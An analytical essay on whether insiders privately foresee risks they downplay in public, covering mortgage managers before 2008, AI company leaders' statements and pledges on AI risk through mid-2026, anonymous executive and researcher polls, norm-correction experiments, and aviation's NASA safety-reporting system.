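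Cheng and colleagues note that the emails in lawsuits that describe mortgage securities as garbage came from people who put together and sold the most complicated securities, and rarely from top executives. In the housing data, much the same kind of people lost the most on their own homes. Some may have despised the products they sold but still trusted the housing market, because bad loans to other people did not seem to threaten house prices everywhere.

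Another possibility is that people knew what a fall in house prices would do but thought one unlikely. Peydró and colleagues cite research by Kristopher Gerardi, Paul Willen and others, who found that analysts before the crash understood that falling prices would cause a huge rise in foreclosures but gave such a fall a very low probability. In the house example, this is a banker with a small p, who knows the danger and buys anyway. If he later said he "knew the risk", he would be telling the truth, but he would not have been hiding a forecast of a crash.

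Many people misjudged housing, but that doesn't mean nobody could have foreseen the crisis. In the World Economic Forum's *Two myths about the 2008 crisis* (2018), the economists Nicola Gennaioli and Andrei Shleifer reject that idea, while pointing out that home buyers, rating agencies and policymakers had bet on housing too.

To support the claim that everyone privately knew, we would need evidence from before the crash, and from an ordinary sample of people in the industry as well as those prosecutors chose. The evidence from the mortgage business does not support it. Most of the managers and chief executives whose personal finances researchers have traced behaved as if prices would hold. A minority of executives at exposed banks may have become worried earlier, and there is proof that a few people, such as Mozilo and Bowen, knew that particular loans were bad. An anonymous poll at the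 Las Vegas conference in early 2006 would therefore probably have reassured regulators. They would have learned more by asking for Bowen's loan reviews later that year.

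## AI company heads from the 2023 extinction statement to June 2026

The heads of the leading AI companies appear to have been alarmed and to have said so publicly, unlike most of the mortgage managers who bought homes at the top of the market, who seem not to have been alarmed at all. In May 2023 the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement warning of human extinction from AI. They kept building the technology, and for the next two years most of what they said about it in public was more optimistic, while people who had spoken to them privately continued to report that the executives were frightened.

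### The 2023 statement

An earlier letter had failed to attract the company heads. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology, called for a six-month pause in developing the largest AI models. More than 1,000 people signed, including Elon Musk, but few of them worked at the leading AI companies. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, complained that the letter lacked "technical nuance about where we need the pause", Fortune (2023) reported.

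The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit group in San Francisco, then circulated a statement that proposed no remedy. In 22 words, its *Statement on AI Risk* called for "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI" to be "a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn* (Roose, 2023) describes how the group gathered signatures. The group first showed the text to a few prominent researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who had left Google in May 2023 so that he could speak freely. (OpenAI's exit contracts at the time restrained former employees from criticising the company.) The text then reached the large AI companies, where some employees signed. By 30 May the group had more than 350 signatures and had confirmed each one by email or in person.

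Dan Hendrycks, who ran the group, told Roose that the statement was a "coming-out" for industry leaders who had voiced their concerns only in private. He thought even people in AI wrongly believed that only a handful of their colleagues were worried. This would be pluralistic ignorance, and one of the statement's declared aims was to create common knowledge. Hendrycks had no poll to support his claim, and his description of leaders who spoke only in private doesn't fit Altman, who had written about the danger on his blog in 2015 and warned a Senate panel about it two weeks before the statement. The statement probably did more for researchers and junior staff, who could now see that their own bosses had signed.

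Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic signed alongside Altman. So did the heads of two smaller developers, Inflection AI and Stability AI, and Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott. The chief executives of Microsoft and Google, Satya Nadella and Sundar Pichai, did not sign, although Microsoft was OpenAI's main backer and Google owned DeepMind. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) noted that nobody from Meta's leadership had signed, and CIO Dive found no signers from Amazon.

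### What followed

It is hard to say how much the statement changed. Altman, Hassabis and Amodei had already met President Biden that month to discuss regulation, and Altman had already backed government licences for the most powerful models. Over the summer, Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta accepted voluntary safety rules that the Biden administration had brokered, according to Fortune. The leaders of Amazon and Meta had not signed the statement, so agreeing to the rules evidently didn't require a belief in extinction risk. Later promises, such as the Frontier AI Safety Commitments that companies made in Seoul in 2024, were voluntary too.

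The most concrete change in company conduct came in September 2023, when Anthropic published a *Responsible Scaling Policy* promising not to train or release models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, eleven other companies later adopted similar frameworks, and legislators in California, New York and the European Union drew on them. But OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047, a binding safety bill that California's legislature passed in 2024, and the governor vetoed it.

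### A change of tone

In February 2015 Altman called superhuman AI "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". In November 2023, six months after signing the statement, he said, "I actually don't think we're all going to go extinct." His September 2024 essay "The Intelligence Age" doesn't mention extinction, and the only drawback it specifies is disruption to jobs. In May 2025, two years after supporting licences, he told a Senate committee that requiring government approval before companies could release powerful models would be "disastrous".

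Amodei's emphasis changed as well. In October 2024 he published "Machines of Loving Grace", a 14,000-word essay about how well things could go. He later said it had been "easier and more fun to write than the negative essay", and that his view of the risks had never changed. He also kept stating those risks, and in September 2025 he put the chance that things would go "really, really badly" at 25%. Hassabis, who had also signed the 2023 statement, declined to give a number in summer 2025 but called the risk "definitely non-zero".

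Altman may have changed his mind, since ChatGPT had mostly done what its users asked. He may also have learned to talk like the head of a large company, with investors, lawyers and regulators listening. This would be preference falsification only if his private view had stayed the same, which his public statements alone can't show.

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute organised another statement, calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. The ban would last until there was broad scientific consensus that the work was safe and "strong public buy-in". The Center for AI Safety counted over 50,000 signatures, including those of five Nobel laureates, religious leaders and politicians from the left and the right, but Altman, Hassabis and Amodei did not sign.

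### Are the warnings a sales pitch?

Many critics doubt that the company heads were ever worried. Warning that a product might end the world advertises how powerful it is. The warning can also be an attempt to get convenient rules. OpenAI could afford a licence more easily than a start-up, and a government preparing for a distant catastrophe may neglect harms that AI is already doing, such as biased decisions. Critics on the left popularised this argument, and the Republican politicians Ted Cruz and JD Vance later made versions of it.

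Obsolete's *Is the AI Doomsday Narrative the Product of a Big Tech Conspiracy?*, published in December 2024, compares the public remarks of the heads of the largest technology firms, most of whom played down the danger of AI. If warnings about AI were a sales tactic, one would expect the firms with the most to sell to warn the loudest. Nadella said in June 2023 that he was "not at all worried" about human-level AI arriving soon. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia makes most of the chips that train AI, compared AI to a microwave oven, while Nvidia's value rose from $421 billion to $3.4 trillion in two years. Musk was the only current head of a very large technology firm who openly described AI as a threat to human existence.

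Altman's 2015 warning also came almost a year before OpenAI existed, when he had no model to advertise. And companies that wanted regulation should have welcomed SB 1047, or at least tried to shape it rather than defeat it.

This doesn't rule out a subtler version of the charge, that the leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic warned while it was useful and softened their language as their companies grew. Talk of world-changing danger may help a young company attract investors and researchers, while an established firm with a trillion-dollar business has more to lose from frightened legislators. The leaders' language did roughly follow this pattern. A company can also oppose a strict state law and still hope for a gentler federal one.

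In May 2025 Anthropic switched on stronger filters to stop its models from helping novices make biological weapons, although it could not show that the danger was real. Some of those filters block legitimate customers by mistake. This is the best evidence against the charge that the warnings are advertising, because a company that only wanted publicity could have published the warning without adding the filters. It supports Anthropic's sincerity about biological weapons, but it is weaker evidence of other companies' sincerity or of sincerity about extinction.

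### What they reportedly say in private

Most accounts of the leaders' private fears come from Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, who co-wrote the standard textbook on AI and signed the 2023 statement. In an interview, *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don’t understand the risks* (2025), he described a conversation with a chief executive he would not name. The executive saw an arms race in which "any one of us can't pull out". He thought that only governments could stop it, and that they would not act without a disaster on the scale of the 1986 Chernobyl nuclear accident.

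Russell went further in New Delhi in February 2026. NDTV's *"Chernobyl-Scale Disaster" Warning In AI Guru Stuart Russell's Note To World* quotes him as saying that nearly all the leading chief executives admitted an enormous risk to humanity and that "privately, they will say, 'I wish I could stop'". He added that only Amodei had said so publicly. Bove (2026), in *Big Tech execs playing ‘Russian roulette’ in the AI arms race*, quotes him as saying that each of them, "I believe, wants to disarm", but that their investors would remove anyone who tried it alone.

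By July he had told the Chernobyl story again on a podcast, which Gardels summarises in *AI Has Entered The ‘Loss Of Control’ Transition*. In this version the executive regards such a disaster as the best case, because otherwise governments will do nothing until a larger and perhaps irreversible catastrophe occurs.

All of these reports come from Russell, and the Chernobyl story comes from a single conversation. When he says "I believe," he is drawing an inference about the other executives rather than reporting what each of them told him. Russell wants governments to regulate AI, so he has a reason to pass on remarks that support regulation, and an executive talking to him has a reason to sound troubled. Still, he has told the central story consistently, and his account of the bind matches what two of the executives had said on the record.

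Other accounts of private conversations are also second-hand. An employee of one of the companies told Obsolete that they had discussed the subject with "basically everyone relevant in very private settings" and had usually found the concern genuine. According to Cade Metz's book *Genius Makers*, Zuckerberg invited Musk to dinner in 2014 and tried to persuade him to tone down his warnings about AI. Zuckerberg worried that lawmakers would come to think companies like his might do harm. Nothing in the story suggests that he was secretly afraid of AI himself.

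The reporters at Axios at least heard the answers themselves. Almost every AI leader they asked named a killer pathogen as the greatest worry, describing a crime that someone else would commit, while Russell's executive feared the race his own company was running. The answers may differ because Axios asked for only one risk. Leaders may also find it easier to tell a journalist about a terrorist than about their own product getting out of control. Axios gives no names and no count, so nobody can check whether the people who spoke to Russell also spoke to its reporters.

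### Pausing if everyone else does

At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, a Bloomberg interviewer asked Hassabis whether he would advocate a pause if every other large AI company in the world were willing to pause. "I think so," he replied. He added that a pause by one company, one country or even the whole West would be no use. New Savanna's *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026) quotes the writer Robert Wright, who noted that advocates of AI safety cheered, but that the answer was easy to give when nobody expected the other companies to agree.

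In a joint session that week, which the World Economic Forum transcribed, Hassabis said that a slightly slower pace might be good but would need coordination. Amodei agreed that he would like more time. When the moderator told him he could just slow down, he answered that "geopolitical adversaries" were building the same technology and that an agreement with them would be very hard to enforce. If the United States stopped selling advanced chips to China, he said, the race would be between him and Hassabis, and he was confident the two of them could work that out.

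Russell says the companies are in a prisoner's dilemma, but Hassabis and Amodei, taken at their word, described an assurance game. Hassabis said he would stop if the others did, even though he could use their pause to pull ahead.

Even in an assurance game, a condition that every company must pause is hard to meet. Suppose that six companies would each pause only if sure of the other five, and that each of the others is 80% likely to join, independently of the rest. The chance that all five join is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. In the two-firm example, being 80% sure of the one rival would be enough to pass the threshold of one half, but 33% is well below it. A signed agreement could solve this by taking effect only when the last company had signed. Hassabis was answering a hypothetical question, and he named no terms and made no commitment for Google DeepMind.

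He became more specific in July 2026, the same month AI company employees published their own letter. Semafor reported that he wanted the United States to set up a standards body that would see new models 30 days before release. If it found major risks, the leading companies could coordinate a slowdown. This proposal offered a way to meet his condition, but it depended on others to set it up.

### Anthropic gives up its pledge

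Anthropic had promised in September 2023 to pause if it couldn't put the required safeguards in place, even if it had to act alone. As recently as May 2025, its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) described that pledge as a public commitment.

The promise had an exception, which Williams and Freund, who work on AI governance at the research organisation GovAI, call an "escape clause". At first it covered only an extreme emergency. From 2024 Anthropic could lower its safeguards if another developer was reaching the same level of capability without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic would then admit the danger and press the American government to act.

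On 24 February 2026 Anthropic went further and rewrote its policy. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) attributes the change to "a collective action problem". If one developer paused and others did not, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic conceded that this situation had not yet arisen. According to Firstpost, it also said governments now cared more about competitiveness than safety.

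The new policy separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It will keep its existing safeguards, publish regular reports on the risks of its models and set itself public safety goals, which it says are not hard commitments. The stricter measures are now recommendations for everyone. An appendix lists three situations in which competitors' behaviour would change Anthropic's own:

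| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has a highly capable model, or soon will, and no competitor is close | Delay as needed until it can show that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
| All competitors with such models can make strong safety cases | Match or exceed their safety, and delay until it can |
| One competitor adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

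The second row is a conditional commitment, and it is more useful than Hassabis's remark because it is in writing. But Anthropic decides whether the evidence about its competitors is strong enough, and it can change the policy, as it did three more times by the end of May. The first row limits a pause to the length of the company's lead, so if Anthropic were four months ahead, it would be promising a delay of at most about four months.

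Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewriting, gave reasons in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that differ from the official one. He does not see the race as a coordination problem. He thought the old policy would soon have required Anthropic to protect its models against state-backed hackers, which it could not do in time without a pause that might last years. Such a pause might have been worthwhile if it had alarmed the world into acting, but he expected a long "grey zone" in which a company can prove neither that its models are safe nor that they are dangerous. His example is Anthropic's filters against biological weapons. Nine months after switching them on, and despite a large trial, the company still lacked compelling evidence that the risk was high. He argued that in those conditions people would think a company that paused was crying wolf.

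In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz accused Anthropic of breaking promises people had relied on. He argued that if a commitment depends on what others do, the company should say so from the start. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, said Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy was binding. He agreed that Anthropic should drop the old policy, which he thought was unworkable, but he wanted the company held to account. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers to warn about AI, said he had never believed the promise. Sam Bowman, a researcher at Anthropic, replied that the company had misjudged how the political climate would develop.

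Williams and Freund were critical of Anthropic's policy change at first but became fairly sympathetic to it. They thought an honest policy was better than a promise the company would not keep, especially because the old policy gave Anthropic a reason to avoid admitting that a model had become dangerous. But they also saw that a real pause would have been a credible signal, and they worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse. Their sharpest criticism was that Anthropic, if it believes the problem is one of collective action, should campaign hard for rules that bind everyone, and they found its efforts too modest.

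### The June 2026 letter

In early June 2026 Altman, Hassabis and Amodei signed another letter, joined by Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft AI and, this time, a Meta executive, Alexandr Wang. The signers asked Congress to make companies that sell synthetic DNA and RNA screen orders, verify customers' identities and keep records. They argued that a lack of expertise had kept biological weapons out of most people's reach, and that AI was eroding this barrier. Two think tanks, the Foundation for American Innovation and the Institute for Progress, organised the letter. Dozens of scientists and security specialists also signed, as did executives from DNA manufacturers. Berkman Klein's *An Open Letter in Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2026) lists among the signers Sayash Kapoor, a researcher known for doubting claims of imminent catastrophe from AI.

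The company heads had by then faced four prominent joint texts in little more than three years:

| Date | What the signers asked for | Who would have to change | Altman, Hassabis and Amodei |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | A six-month pause on the largest models | AI companies | None signed |
| May 2023 | Priority for the risk of extinction | Nobody in particular | All signed |
| October 2025 | A ban on superintelligence until it is safe and has public support | AI companies | None signed |
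| June 2026 | Legal checks on orders for synthetic DNA | DNA manufacturers | All signed |

The company heads signed when the request would put little burden on their own companies. Four cases are not many, though, and they may have had better reasons. Altman objected to the vagueness of the first text, and critics of the third complained that it lacked any detail about how a ban would work. The request in the DNA letter, by contrast, was backed by a bill that Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar had introduced in February. *AI CEOs from OpenAI, Anthropic, and Microsoft set aside their rivalry* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes Josh Wentzel of the Foundation for American Innovation, who described the request as "bipartisan, concrete, achievable, and noncontroversial."

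The subject made agreement easier too. The threat in the letter is a terrorist, not an AI company, so nobody had to admit that their own product might escape control. No company would fall behind by signing, since the proposed law would not slow AI development. The leaders also shared an interest in preventing an attack, because a disaster involving one company's model would probably bring harsh rules for all of them.

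The DNA manufacturers were in a different position because they were asking Congress to regulate them. Many of the largest already screen orders voluntarily, and two of the signing firms, Twist Bioscience and Ansa Biotechnologies, belong to an industry body that has promoted screening since 2009. Screening costs money, so a law requiring it would remove the advantage of competitors that don't screen. Quartz (2026) reported that opponents consider it subjective to decide which sequences are dangerous and argue that compliance could burden smaller companies. Several earlier bills to require screening had failed to pass Congress.

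## Anonymous polls of executives and experts

Outsiders learn what the heads of AI companies fear in private mainly from the executives' confidants, who don't say which executives are worried or how many. An anonymous poll puts the same question directly to everyone surveyed. If 70 of 100 executives tick "worried" and only five have ever said so in public, outsiders learn that a private concern exists and roughly how common it is.

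The poll doesn't show why the other 65 kept quiet. Those executives may know that most of their colleagues agree with them, but fear customers or the government. So the pollster also needs to ask what respondents think the others believe, as Westphal and Bednar asked company directors. If 70% tick "worried" but respondents estimated 30% on average, the result would surprise most of them. If they estimated 68% on average, most already knew, and something other than misjudging their colleagues explains the silence. Some of any gap may be guesswork, as with the public's climate estimates, but researchers can reduce this problem by paying people for accurate estimates or asking how sure they are.

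### Yale's polls of chief executives

Jeffrey Sonnenfeld, a management professor at Yale, regularly polls the chief executives who come to his private conferences. In June 2023, about two weeks after the heads of the AI companies signed the extinction statement, he asked whether AI could destroy humanity. *42% of CEOs say AI could destroy humanity*, a CNN article by Egan, reports that of 119 chief executives, 8% said it could happen in five years, 34% said ten years, and 58% said it could never happen and they were "not worried".

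The answers CNN reported included no option for someone who thought AI might destroy humanity in 30 years, or who didn't know. The question also asked what AI could do, not how likely it was, so an executive who put the chance at one in a thousand could have given the same answer as one who put it at one in two. In the same poll, 58% said people were not overstating the potential catastrophe. If all 119 answered both questions, at least 16% of them said both that AI could never destroy humanity and that the danger was not overstated. They may have had a smaller catastrophe in mind, but the overlap is a reason not to rely heavily on the 42%.

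The poll showed a divided group rather than a hidden consensus, and most respondents ran companies that buy AI rather than build it. A week later, *Speculative headlines about artificial intelligence are missing the point* (Sonnenfeld and Tian, 2023) reported remarks by named participants. Doug McMillon of Walmart talked about supply chains, and James Quincey of Coca-Cola about advertisements made by customers. Both had taken the poll, but nobody outside Yale knows how either answered. None of the 42% seems to have come forward.

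Sonnenfeld's later polls were about President Trump's economic policy, and this time most chief executives agreed. Fortune (2025) reported that 100 of them met in Washington in March 2025 with 60 mayors, policymakers and journalists. Sonnenfeld asked how far the stock market would have to fall before chief executives should voice their concerns collectively. Of those who answered, 44% chose a fall of 20%, 22% chose 30%, 10% chose 50%, and 24% said speaking out wasn't their role.

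On 6 April, *CEOs had said they’d speak out against Trump if stocks sink 20%* (Ma, 2025) reported that the Nasdaq index had fallen more than 20% from its peak and the S&P 500 index 17%, and that most executives were still avoiding public criticism. The poll question hadn't specified a starting point for the fall, and the fall since the poll was smaller. Trump suspended many of the new tariffs on 9 April and shares recovered, so the chief executives never had to decide whether their condition had been met. Sonnenfeld told the Wall Street Journal that they wanted trade associations to take the lead because "they don't want to be the lightning rod". The Business Roundtable, which represents large companies, had already warned that the tariffs could do major harm, while supporting Trump's aim of fairer trade deals.

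The most detailed poll took place at the next Washington meeting, on 17 September 2025. According to Axios' *Most CEOs say Trump policy has harmed their businesses, new survey finds* (2025), 70 unidentified executives answered. Of these, 71% said tariffs had harmed their business, 74% said the courts were right to find the tariffs illegal, and 80% said Trump's pressure on the Federal Reserve's chair to cut interest rates was not in the country's interest.

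Some of the question wording invited criticism. Chief Executive's *At CEO Forum In Washington, Little Support For Trump Economic Policies* lists a question on whether it was right to use tariffs to "interfere in the peaceful, domestic political events of foreign countries", to which 82% said no. The organisers also summarised the results loosely. In *Behind closed doors, our top CEOs say Trump is bad for business*, Sonnenfeld and Henriques (2025) described a "near unanimous verdict" against Trump's policies, although on each of the three main questions, 20 to 29% of respondents did not give the critical answer.

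The group was probably not hostile to Trump's party. The Independent quotes Sonnenfeld as saying that his groups of chief executives are 70 to 75% Republican. But Republicans who accept invitations from a professor who criticises the president in print may be more critical of Trump than other Republicans are.

The discussion at the meeting is more informative than the poll percentages. Chief Executive reported that executives who were asked directly about the president's policies gave guarded answers. Many praised him, and most of those pressed for details said they were raising any concerns privately with the White House. People at the same off-the-record meeting were much more critical in an anonymous poll than aloud, possibly because administration officials attended. Sonnenfeld and Henriques remember franker talk, including a comparison of Trump's movement with Maoism that drew no protest.

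Sonnenfeld told Axios that the executives were "all afraid of being marginalized" by the White House. If so, learning that 71% of their peers agreed would not have protected them, and publishing the poll seems to have changed little. The leaders of Ford, Nike, Walmart and others had already discussed in public what tariffs were doing to their own businesses, but they mostly avoided criticising the president who had imposed them.

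In February 2026 the Supreme Court struck down most of the tariffs. *We heard CEOs rip into Trump’s tariffs behind the scenes* (Sonnenfeld, Tian and Henriques, 2026) presented the ruling as a vindication of the chief executives. Its figures seem to come from the September poll, since it repeats a manufacturer's remark from that meeting. The plaintiffs were small businesses, including a maker of educational toys, and a group of states.

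A month later Brady (2026), in *‘Shell-shocked’ CEOs may soon break their silence on Trump*, quoted a chief executive who felt a legal duty to shareholders not to endanger the company by speaking. She also reported that more than 60 chief executives had signed a letter protesting the conduct of federal immigration officers in Minnesota. The signers she named, including the heads of Target, 3M and Best Buy, all run companies based in that state. Brady doesn't connect the letter with the Yale polls. The events were happening where the signers' employees lived, and with more than 60 signers, no single executive was the main target for criticism.

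### Surveys that asked both questions

*What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Julian Michael, Ari Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) reports a survey of 480 people in language technology, conducted in May and June of that year, a few months before ChatGPT appeared. About two-thirds of them had published regularly in the field's main venues, roughly 5% of everyone who had. Respondents said whether they agreed with a series of disputed claims and estimated what share of the field would agree. None of the published Yale questions asked the chief executives to estimate one another's answers in this way.

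Only 17% agreed that larger versions of existing techniques would be enough to solve practically any important problem in the field, but the average estimate of that share was 47%. Miller describes a similar mistake in a much older study of students at Vassar, a liberal American college. The students overestimated how liberal their peers were, apparently because the most liberal students and teachers were the most vocal. In 2022 the people who believed in scale were also highly visible, since they were building the largest models. Progress since then has been closer to what that minority expected, so a poll can show what a field believes without showing who is right.

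In the same survey, 36% of respondents thought it plausible that decisions made by AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. Very few of them said so publicly at the time. No one seems to have repeated the survey on a similar scale.

In *Beliefs about Climate Beliefs* (2019), Matto Mildenberger and Dustin Tingley used six surveys in the United States and China to ask the public, political elites and intellectual elites about their own climate views and their estimates of other people's. Every group underestimated how many people held pro-climate views, which is pluralistic ignorance. Respondents' estimates also leaned towards their own opinions, which is false consensus, so people who doubted climate change thought doubt was more common than other people did.

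Miller suggests that one cause of this mistake is that the media give people who deny climate change far more attention than their numbers justify. A legislator who underestimates how many voters worry about the climate will also overestimate the political risk of voting for new rules, whatever his colleagues believe.

### What AI researchers say they fear

Surveys of AI researchers on risk seem to contradict one another, mostly because they ask different things. In 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues asked 2,778 researchers for the probability that advanced AI would cause human extinction or something similarly bad. Depending on the wording, between 38 and 51% put it at 10% or more. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, objected that this approach treats researchers as forecasters and hides how uncertain and varied their views are. They instead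 asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?", and only 3% named an existential risk.

A person can think AI has a 10% chance of ending humanity and still worry most about misinformation, because misinformation is already happening. The 3% therefore measures researchers' priorities, not how many of them are concerned about existential risk. Karanam, who coded most of the answers, says a larger group worried about controlling advanced AI. The answers about existential risk, control, advanced AI, safety and human disempowerment add up to 12%, which is an upper limit because one answer could count in several categories. The most common worries were malicious use and misuse, at about 10% each.

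The survey came out in March 2026, but the researchers ran it in June and July 2024. They invited 99,516 people, and their 7.6% response rate counts everyone who opened the questionnaire. They analysed answers from 4,260 people, about 4% of those invited. They complain that an organisation focused on existential risk ran the earlier survey, but they had leanings of their own, since they describe existential risk as speculative.

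In a newer study by MIT FutureTech and the University of Queensland, 272 researchers put the chance that dangerous AI capabilities would cause a catastrophe by 2030 at 12% with efforts to prevent one and above 20% without them, according to Axios. But they counted as a catastrophe anything that killed more than a million people or did $100 billion of damage, which a single bad hurricane can do.

| Survey | Researchers | What they were asked | Result |
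|---|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues, run in 2023 | 2,778 | Probability of extinction or something as bad | 38–51% said at least 10% |
| O’Donovan and colleagues, run in 2024 | 4,260 | The one thing that worries them most | 3% named existential risk |
| MIT FutureTech and Queensland, reported in 2026 | 272 | Probability of a catastrophe by 2030 from dangerous capabilities | 12% |

These results don't show what researchers think their colleagues believe, and they give little information about the staff of frontier labs. In the 2024 survey, 77% of respondents worked at universities or research organisations, and the rest included government employees as well as people from industry. Karanam found that about 3% of respondents in both academia and industry named existential risk, but most companies that employ AI researchers are not frontier labs. There seems to be no public poll that asked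 frontier lab staff for both their own views and their estimates of their colleagues' views.

A poll of the labs' chief executives would be hard to keep anonymous because there are so few of them. In a poll of six people, a unanimous result reveals everybody's answer, and if five say they are worried, each of those five can work out that four of the others agree. An old survey method can protect respondents by having each person privately toss a coin, tick "worried" if it lands heads, and answer truthfully if it lands tails. A tick then doesn't reveal whether that person is worried, but the pollster can still estimate the total. If 75% tick "worried", about 50% did so because of the coin and 25% because they are worried. That 25% is half of the people who answered truthfully, so the pollster can estimate that about half of all respondents are worried.

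The coin adds noise. If W people out of N are really worried, the typical error in the estimated share is

√(N − W) / N.

If 50 out of 100 people are worried, the standard error is about 7 percentage points, which is tolerable. If three out of six are worried, it is 29 points, so the poll could easily suggest that nobody is worried, or that nearly everybody is. There are so few heads of frontier labs that their answers would be almost useless, even if the method made them feel safe enough to respond.

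### What happens when people learn the truth

The best-known evidence that correcting a mistaken belief can change behaviour comes from Saudi Arabia, where husbands usually had the final word on whether their wives worked. For *Misperceived Social Norms* (2020), Leonardo Bursztyn, Alessandra González and David Yanagizawa-Drott surveyed 500 married men aged 18 to 35 in Riyadh, in sessions of about 30 men from the same part of the city. Each man said in confidence whether women should be allowed to work outside the home, then estimated how many others in his session agreed, with a reward for accuracy. While 87% agreed, the average estimate was about 63%, and roughly three-quarters of the men guessed too low.

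The researchers then told a random half of the men the true figure for their session. Finally, every man chose between an online gift card and signing his wife up for a job-matching service. Of the men who had heard the figure, 32% chose the service, compared with 23% of those who had not.

When the researchers contacted the men again three to five months later, about 16% of the informed men's wives had applied for a job outside the home, compared with 6% of the other men's wives. About 6% had been to an interview, compared with 1%. About 9% had such a job, compared with 7%, a difference that could be due to chance. These later figures rely on husbands' reports, and men who had learned that their neighbours approved of working wives may have been readier to mention a job application. The sign-ups don't have this weakness, since the researchers observed them directly. They also suggest that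 the low estimates were more than guesses, because correcting them changed what men did.

An American experiment is more relevant to speaking in public. Shortly before the 2016 election, Bursztyn, Georgy Egorov and Stefano Fiorin offered people in strongly Republican states a donation in their name to an anti-immigration group. Just over half accepted when the choice was private, but only about a third did when others might find out. Among people first told that Trump was certain to win their state, the gap disappeared. Learning what their neighbours thought had made them willing to show in public a view they already held.

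Other corrections have failed, including one in which Geiger and colleagues told participants about the climate consensus. Mildenberger and Tingley had found that similar information raised support for climate policies, so the result may depend on the country, the policy or how researchers present the figures.

Davide Cantoni, David Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Protests as Strategic Games*, asked university students in Hong Kong whether they planned to join a large pro-democracy march in 2016 and how many of their fellow students they thought would. They then told some of them how many really planned to go. This correction backfired among students who had underestimated the turnout, making them less likely to march. They probably thought the march could succeed without them, and marching carried some risk.

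### Would it work on executives?

A Saudi husband loses nothing if his neighbours' wives stay at home. He mainly worries about what the neighbours will think, and learning their real views removes much of that worry. A chief executive deciding whether to slow down is in the collective-action version of the two-firm example, where better news about the others changes nothing. The results from the students in Hong Kong suggest that such news can even discourage action. If several companies are about to warn the public, another can stay silent, let them take the blame and still benefit from any rule that follows.

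The Saudi men could also act alone and fairly quietly, whereas an executive who speaks out does so in front of investors and the government. The main obstacle for the chief executives at Yale seems to have been the White House, and their colleagues' opinions could not protect them from it.

Correcting executives' beliefs about what their peers think should work better when they are afraid of looking foolish to one another, like directors who each think they are the only one with doubts. An industry's technical staff may also be in this position if the most outspoken people in the field are the most confident. But the heads of the leading AI companies said publicly in May 2023 that they took the risk of extinction from AI seriously, so they would probably learn very little from a poll asking whether they are worried.

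Pollsters would get more useful answers by asking executives whether they would accept a binding limit that covered all their competitors, and how many other executives they think would accept it. Demis Hassabis said on stage in Davos that he would accept roughly this kind of limit. If most of the others privately agree with him but doubt that their rivals do, the results could make negotiations easier to start, though they could not show that executives would keep their word. Anonymity makes it safer to admit a fear, but it also means that nobody can hold respondents to a promise. In March 2025, 76% of the chief executives polled at Yale said how far the market would have to fall before they should speak out together, but their answers did not commit any of them to doing so.

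## Laws that protect or require speaking about risk

An anonymous poll can show that people in an industry are worried, but a regulator trying to prevent accidents needs to know what went wrong, when and on whose equipment. Anyone who supplies these details is easy to identify, so few people will do so unless they are promised protection from retaliation or punishment. American aviation has offered such protection for half a century.

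### How pilots report their own mistakes

On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington's Dulles airport flew into a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Weeks earlier, a United crew had nearly hit the same high ground. United had warned its pilots, but the warning never reached TWA. AOPA's *NASA ASRS Reports*, a guide from an American pilots' association, traces the Aviation Safety Reporting System to the lack of information-sharing revealed after a crash that year.

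The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American flying, launched a voluntary reporting programme in April 1975. Pilots had little reason to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences, and by August the FAA had arranged for NASA to receive the reports instead. According to the FAA's official guidance, *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), each form has a strip with the reporter's name and contact details, which NASA staff can use to ask questions. They stamp the strip with the time, return it to the reporter without keeping a copy, and delete anything in the report that could identify the people involved. NASA (2021) says it also removes companies' names. The FAA has promised not to ask for the reports, and a federal regulation bars it from using them to punish anyone.

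The protection does not cover crimes or accidents. NASA sends reports of crimes to the Justice Department and reports of accidents to the federal accident investigators without removing the names, and the FAA receives both.

The reporter also gets something in return. The FAA may learn of a mistake in another way, for instance from a radar recording, and it can still rule that the pilot broke the rules. But it won't impose a fine or suspend the pilot's licence if four conditions hold:

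- The violation was inadvertent.
- It involved no crime, accident or sign of incompetence.
- The FAA has not found the pilot in violation during the previous five years.
- The pilot can prove having sent NASA a report within ten days.

The returned strip is the proof. According to AOPA, pilots often file for the sake of this waiver.

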